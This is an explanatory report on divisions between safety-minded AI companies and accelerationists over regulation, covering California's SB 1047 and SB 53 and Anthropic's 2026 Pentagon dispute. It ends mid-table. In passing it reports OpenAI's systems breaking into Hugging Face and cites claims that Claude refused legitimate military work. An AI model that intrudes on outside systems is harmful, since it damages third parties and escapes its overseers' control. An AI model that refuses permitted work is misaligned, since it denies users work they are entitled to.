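# Whether safety-minded technology companies will break with the accelerationists over AI regulation

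## The two camps and what would count as a split

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and their investors disagree over how much governments should regulate it. The dispute became public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and by the end of 2026 it had spread to state legislatures, Congress and the US midterm elections. In this report, the safety-minded camp consists of companies, executives and donors who say advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want binding rules on its developers. The accelerationist camp consists of companies, investors and officials who want AI developed faster and oppose most rules made specifically for its developers. These names describe positions and imply nothing about motives, since people in both camps have a lot of money at stake.

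### Who stands where in late 2026

In mid-September 2026 The New York Times published a guide that sorted the main executives under four headings: slow down, speed up, in the middle, and shifted. Business Standard also ran the guide, under the title *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

The newspaper listed only one executive under "slow down", Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and in 2021 started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supported bills in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and asked for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues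 instead for slowing down, a policy he had named "pacing" in September. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his November proposals would let regulators block the training or release of models above set capability thresholds if safeguards lag behind.

Critics on both sides contest Anthropic's place in the camp. Some call it hypocritical to warn about a technology while advancing it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of that charge from the safety side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to set a good example while doing so, and he finds the example "woefully inadequate". In October 2026, after the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company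 as on the defensive.

The best-known accelerationists come from venture capital and the chip industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, also an investor, was President Trump's AI czar and later co-chaired his council of science advisers. Jensen Huang spoke out against new rules in September 2026, when he was chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's AI chips. Accelerationists argue that regulation slows useful inventions, may let China overtake the United States, and imposes costs that fall hardest on small firms that cannot afford compliance departments. They also suspect the safety-minded of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry has shaped to serve itself.

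*Doomers and boosters*, an AFP guide that ran in The Standard, goes too far in calling this group "fundamentally opposed to regulation". Sacks denies that he and his allies oppose all regulation. By June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised interventions were worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. These executives object to government acting unpredictably, so they seem to want some rules, if light ones.

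Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta sit between the camps, though on the question of rules Meta fits better with Nvidia. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, publicly supported Amodei's September essay but said the details needed work. In July he had proposed an auditing body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would supervise, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, prefers rules for particular uses of AI and has often described missing out on its benefits as the larger danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that every lab must move at a safe speed, but he did not endorse a coordinated slowdown and has warned that rules delaying American models would give China the lead. *分散还是集中* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, groups Meta with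 Nvidia among the companies that want government to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone.

Two leaders have changed position, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has done so more than once. He told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, but by mid-2025 he was describing progress as gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's own systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, he agreed with Amodei that development should slow. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. "It is not a natural position for me to be excited about," Altman wrote that day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced.

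The proposal names no law, however. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, a few hours after Amodei had published an outline for legislation. Altman has moved a long way on the danger and a shorter way on the remedy. (He did say in September that he would welcome a federal framework, and that companies need not wait for one.)

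Elon Musk is harder to place in either camp. In 2014 he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he later founded the AI company xAI and spent heavily to elect Trump, who rejects limits on AI. In September 2026 he posted that "Dario is right".

### Where the maps disagree

NPR's own guide, published the same month by Texas Public Radio as *The AI safety debate is confusing*, sorts people by worldview and rejects the idea of a contest between two sides. Its factions include accelerationists, a nationalist "tech right", a populist right around Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, "safetyists" who campaign and do research, and effective altruists who mostly fund such work. It also includes critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who care more about bias and surveillance today than about extinction later, and a group that regards AI as "normal technology".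 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who named that last view, compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025).

OpenAI's classification depends heavily on the method of sorting. The New York Times classed Altman as "shifted". NPR put Brockman with the tech right because he founded the super PAC Leading the Future with Andreessen and Horowitz. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AFP placed the whole company in a cautious middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three placements are defensible, since each guide picked a different person or a different kind of evidence.

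The New York Times map is more useful than NPR's guide for a question about companies, because it records what executives ask for. But the newspaper sorted executives by the speed they want and politicians by whether they would regulate, as if these were one scale. Sacks's position shows that they are not. He appears under "speed up", yet he supported Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to slow down and objected only to a law, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not*. NPR's guide is better on everyone outside the companies, including possible allies whom a list of chief executives leaves out.

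### How the labels arose

Accelerationism in its present sense started as a parody. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, several anonymous accounts on Twitter, now X, launched "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022 to mock effective altruism. Effective altruists try to measure how much good each donated dollar does, and many had concluded that preventing human extinction saves the most lives. They ranked AI high among the possible causes of extinction. The parodists argued that anything that slows progress leads to deaths that technology would have prevented. In 2023 Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, was behind one of the accounts.

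In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Musk signed it, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Altman, who then led the most prominent AI company, did sign another statement that year on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, so he was on record about the danger before the camps had hardened.

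Andreessen wrote the best-known replies from the other side. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of extinction were overblown. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. Accelerationists now call their opponents "doomers", and Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Few of those opponents call themselves doomers.

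### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Legislators need measurable criteria, so they tend to use computing power and money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that trains a small model to read X-rays would fall far below both the computing and financial thresholds.

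Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called weights, and whoever has the weights has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. A criminal can also download it and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

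Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California makes frontier developers publish a safety framework. If Congress passed a weaker rule with full preemption, developers in California would have to follow only the weaker rule. Under floor preemption, a federal law replaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place, as the US minimum wage does. Anthropic says that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and should leave matters such as child safety to the states. OpenAI published a framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the scheme depends.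 States would therefore lose their powers before anyone had built the replacement.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's models or safety practices. Without one, the public has only the company's own account. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic and other large firms disagreed about the proposal.

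### Danger, government and power

Much of the confusion about who belongs in which camp comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI is dangerous, whether government should act, and who should hold the power AI confers.

The companies disagree less about AI's dangers than their insults suggest. Huang says that companies should never innovate so fast that they release unsafe products, and Sacks accepts that a model could enable a truly damaging cyberattack. There are real sceptics, though, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who has dismissed warnings of extinction for years.

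They disagree about the role of government. Sacks argues that a developer already faces enormous product-liability claims if its model does serious harm, that customers avoid models that misbehave, and that labs that fear superintelligence can simply agree not to build it. There is some support for his argument, since Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks without any law requiring it.

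The reply is that a cautious firm loses ground to rivals that carry on. OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs kept to similar standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei describes. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the expected harms are small enough for courts and customers to deter. Someone who thinks they are can take the danger seriously and still oppose every new rule.

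People also disagree about how widely power over AI should be shared. In August 2026 a guest on the podcast All-In claimed that Amodei had privately said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied it, and a public argument followed. Sacks said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread around, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to concentrate. Amodei called that a false choice. He argued that fair procedures tie power to rules rather than to people, just as courts protect the weak better than vigilantes do. He also argued that open weights shift power to whoever owns the most chips, because running AI at scale takes so much computing.

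Zuckerberg is closer to Sacks here, seeing control by a few companies as the real danger. All three men assume the technology is extraordinarily powerful, so agreement on that point doesn't resolve their dispute. The theme of power also predates the current line-up, appearing in the title of Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023).

### Four degrees of separation

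No standard test exists for when a disagreement within an industry becomes a split. The scale below is this reference's own yardstick.

1. Leaders make opposed statements.
2. Companies take opposed sides on a named bill or rule.
3. They fund or join rival organisations.
4. At least two frontier labs hold together across several disputes for a year or more, at a cost to themselves.

Statements come first because they commit a company to little, and Altman's record shows how fast they can change. A position on a named bill is harder to disown, since legislators and rivals remember it. Organisations have staff and budgets and tend to outlast the bill that prompted them. The fourth degree requires two labs because one company alone, however persistent, is only a dissenter. It requires several disputes because firms can share an interest in one bill and nothing else. The cost might be a lost contract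 or a delayed product. A rule that burdens a company's competitors more than the company itself would not count as a cost, and a large donation is weak evidence if the donor can easily afford it.

A hypothetical case shows where the second degree ends. Two frontier labs, Alder and Birch, disagree over an Ohio bill that would make developers report serious AI accidents within three days. Alder's lobbyist testifies for the bill, Birch's asks the committee to reject it, and the two chief executives insult each other online for a week. Both firms stay in the same trade association, neither funds a group that works against the other, and the next spring they support a child-safety bill together. Their split remains at the second degree because they have only taken opposite sides on a named bill. It would have reached the third degree if Alder had left the association and funded a new one to campaign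 for accident reporting against Birch's association.

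## California's safety bills of 2024 and 2025

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first American bill on which AI companies took opposing positions in writing. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and over the following months the large developers sent letters about it to legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that met much less resistance from the companies it covers.

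### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed at the end of August 2024, applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

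Most of the duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down, and publish a redacted copy. Before release it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

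Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be criminal if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm did not count if the model had only repeated information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

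The attorney general could have sued over any breach. If a breach hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those penalties would have been up to $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. A court would have asked whether the developer took "reasonable care", the ordinary legal test for negligence, and compared its protocol with those of similar developers.

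### Anthropic's amendments

An earlier version went further, and Anthropic opposed it. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities.

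Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state to punish those that lied about them. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic argued that an AI developer owes a duty that a laptop maker does not, because the developer can train its model to refuse. Courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it.

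The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares the main requests with the text that passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though a new board and an existing agency received some of its powers |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging reasonable care | Included |
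| Limit lawsuits before any harm to missing or dishonest protocols and imminent danger | Large penalties limited to harm or imminent danger; court orders still available for any breach |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
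| Leave contractors out of whistleblower protection | Contractors kept in |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. The company wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and it still worried that auditors would apply vague standards and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

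Anthropic supported SB 1047 less than later accounts often suggest. It spent July trying to narrow the bill, and in August it gave a balanced opinion of the amended version. It already had the kind of protocol the bill required, so it had less to lose than a developer starting from nothing. But the amended bill would have exposed Anthropic itself to audits and lawsuits, and the company told the governor in a letter that the compliance burden was feasible. That weakened the other developers' case while he was deciding.

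### The opponents' letters

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener, copying in Newsom, on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national-security matter for federal agencies, which have the expertise. He said that states setting up their own offices would compete for a small pool of specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He suggested that states deal with narrower problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring.

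Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board only to say that a state should not supervise such things.

Anthropic agreed that the federal government was in theory the better regulator but doubted that Congress would act in time. Its disagreement with OpenAI was therefore largely about what Washington would do, and Anthropic's forecast has held up better. Kwon's letter relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025, and Congress had passed no substitute by the time California enacted its second bill. SB 1047 would in any case have yielded to any federal law that preempted it.

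Meta's objection was more specific. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet testing standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered that the bill neither covered start-ups nor banned open-sourcing. Both statements were true of the final text, but they did not resolve Meta's problem, because developers had to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and so had no control over the copies that others modified.

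Google and Microsoft also opposed the bill. Both sent lawmakers long letters that, like Meta's, said little about whistleblowers, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed attack on the bill in a 14-page letter dated 2 August. It argued that the bill would cover start-ups, threaten their founders with perjury charges and require a "kill switch" that hackers could exploit. The firm also thought the bill unconstitutional, because states may not place excessive burdens on trade with other states, and unnecessary, because building a bioweapon is already a crime.

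The firm based its claim about start-ups on a weak count. It cited three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations and predicted that the number would soon triple. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three examples (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1) were trained from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times higher. The letter also noted that many start-ups had raised over $100 million, but raising that much is different from spending it on computing for a single model.

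Other objections were sound at the time, and the August amendments addressed several of them. They removed the perjury clause, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. Marc Andreessen still opposed the bill at the end of the month, which makes sense because his firm's letter also raised a broader objection that no amendment could have met. American software law had generally let companies build what they liked and regulated products when they reached customers, while SB 1047 regulated development itself.

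### Musk and the laboratory employees

On 26 August Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that he described this as "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. Democrats were divided as well. Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed the bill, though its author was a Democrat from their own city.

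About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement urging support for SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon expand access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, xAI's head of legal, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google.

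Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* relayed a count of 37 signatories of the statement who still worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They were a small fraction of each company's staff, so the statement is poor evidence of what most employees thought. It does show that people disagreed about the bill within companies as well as between them.

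### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by size and cost, although a small specialised model might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large model performing a trivial task would face strict standards while a smaller one in a hospital or a power station might face none.

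Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that Governor Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a rule can cover models it should leave out and miss models it should cover. But they suggest the need for a broader law based on how models are used, and Newsom did not later sign one.

Newsom gave OpenAI the veto it had lobbied for, but he also rejected the company's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in addressing the national-security risks of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing.

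When Newsom vetoed the bill, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. It also reported that Newsom was turning to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other researchers for advice on what to do next.

### SB 53

Those advisers became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on it. The new bill dropped the mandatory shutdown capability, the annual audits and the penalties for causing critical harm. According to his office, it wrote into law the voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

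Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised this kind of size threshold in 2024. His acceptance of it in 2025 suggests that the duties SB 1047 attached to the threshold mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

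Those large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

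Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, this time without hedging. It preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and repeated that it would prefer a federal law but would not wait for one. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal and international safety frameworks (OpenAI, 2025). The final law includes a narrow version of that idea, allowing the state to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed this provision as a route to a national standard, and Meta called the law a positive step. Both companies are better described as accepting the law than supporting it.

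Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations including the Chamber of Progress continued their opposition with SB 53. The investment firm acknowledged that the new bill treated start-ups more carefully but repeated its objection to regulating how AI is developed. Some opponents were also seeking a federal ban on state AI laws, which would have made the bill's details irrelevant.

### The safety plan under both bills

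Both bills required a written safety plan, and this requirement is the clearest example of why a company might oppose one bill and accept the other. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, publishes a plan, follows it and releases the model. Criminals then use the model to black out part of a city, causing $600 million of damage.

Under SB 1047, the developer's lawyers would have had to defend the adequacy of its safety plan. The attorney general could have argued that competitors ran tougher tests and that a careful company would have noticed the danger. If the court agreed, the penalty could have reached $20 million, and the developer might also have owed damages for its share of the destruction. The developer would have learned whether its plan was good enough only after the disaster. An auditor would also have examined its compliance every year.

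Under SB 53, the attorney general asks whether a developer published a plan, kept to it and described it honestly. A developer whose model caused a blackout would owe no penalty under that law if it had done all three, although the victims could still sue for ordinary negligence. If it had skipped a promised test, it could owe up to $1 million even without a blackout. Because the penalty is small and developers can avoid it by keeping their own promises, those that had already published such plans gave up little by accepting SB 53, while competitors without them had to catch up.

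SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024 in several details, including the 15-day deadline and the narrower protection for whistleblowers. But it omits the half of the proposal meant to make safety plans effective. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It called for stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their plans but lets them promise very little. Anthropic endorsed it anyway, nine months before Amodei called for stricter rules. By the time he did, several states were considering bills to require the independent audits that California had dropped.

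## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over what the military could do with Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Microsoft and the Chamber of Progress, each of which had opposed one of California's safety bills, supported Anthropic in court.

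### Two limits and an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

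That autumn the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar clause. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

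Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He did not object to military work as such. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. His formal notice reached the company on 4 March.

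### What a designation does

A designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems and stop other contractors from building that supplier's products into them. For example, a firm that makes radar for the Navy and also sells weather instruments to farmers could not use Claude to write the radar's software, but it could still use Claude to answer the farmers' emails. Hegseth's announcement would have made the firm give up Claude altogether. Lin found no legal authority for that wider boycott.

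Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Investors still valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a private company adding its own limits to those already in the law.

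The definition of lethal autonomous warfare might matter to a commander if, for example, forty drones were approaching a ship and its defences had to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The crew would need to know before the attack whether the definition covered this. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

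Buying from another company would not have fully solved the department's problem, because its contractors were using Claude too. Michael made this point on CNBC, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced. He said weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain, and a tool they cannot use for weapons development is a risk to it. There was also some evidence that Claude had refused legitimate work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, says the court record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

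Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it appeared to. The Pentagon offered new wording shortly before the deadline, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

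Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with operations. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's limits would hardly have restricted the Pentagon if it wanted neither use, and Anthropic gained little by insisting on them if the law already banned both. The real disagreement was over who would decide the doubtful cases. The Pentagon had a serious argument that it should, because voters can remove a president but can't remove a company's chief executive.

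The evidence that officials saw Anthropic as a danger is weaker. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Michael later called Mythos a separate national-security matter because of those abilities.

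### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and its web page about the deal is dated 2 March. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the department's demands, which would mean accepting all lawful uses.

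Amodei gave a different account in a staff memo that The Information published. OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". Both accounts can be true, since a company can accept every lawful use in its contract and still build safeguards into the product. Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his memo is weak evidence of how good those safeguards were.

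Employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief (a submission from outsiders to a case) supporting Anthropic on 13 March and another in April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed in a personal capacity. Neither company filed in its own name in that court before the September ruling, nor did any other frontier lab.

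### What the industry defended

A company that backed Anthropic in court could have been defending Anthropic's limits on the use of AI, or any supplier's freedom to refuse the government's terms without punishment. Only the first is a position on AI safety, since the second would appeal equally to military suppliers outside the AI industry.

The trade groups argued the second. In early March, associations representing Google, Apple and others warned Trump about the consequences of designating "any one American company", as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported. Four groups then went to court together:

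- the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA)
- the Information Technology Industry Council, which Anthropic later left
- the Software & Information Industry Association
- TechNet, a network of technology executives

TechNet and other groups filed briefs in Washington in March and April and supported Anthropic again in California in June. In the April brief, they said they were writing about the risks to federal procurement (TechNet, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech*, quotes their objection to letting agencies bypass the law "at presidential or secretarial command". CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the government normally reserves designations like Anthropic's for foreign adversaries and should follow proper procedure. These arguments do not depend on whether Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons.

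Microsoft filed a brief in California on 10 March asking for a temporary restraining order that would have frozen the designation while the judge considered it (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft sells a lot of software to the Pentagon, so it had its own reasons to worry about how the department treats suppliers.

Free-market organisations also backed Anthropic. The Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress signed a brief with civil-liberties groups, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed separately. The Chamber of Progress was consistent in opposing SB 53 and then defending Anthropic, because in both cases a government was telling an AI developer what to do. The administration's threat to force Anthropic to supply its product on the government's terms is harder to reconcile with its opposition to most rules for AI developers.

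Two prominent trade groups, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, had made no statement on the dispute by the end of May, according to Lee. Both had praised Trump's AI framework in March. They may have stayed silent because they agreed with the Pentagon or because they did not want to offend an ally.

The Washington court's docket shows only one brief from outside government defending the designation, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. After the California ruling, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

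Religious scholars defended the limits themselves. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed briefs for Anthropic in March and April. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the group asked the full Washington court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. The Faith Family Technology Network also filed a brief for Anthropic, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined one from a group of investors.

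### Two courts and the designation in November 2026

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws with different routes for judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026). The courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology |
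| Does a hostile motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
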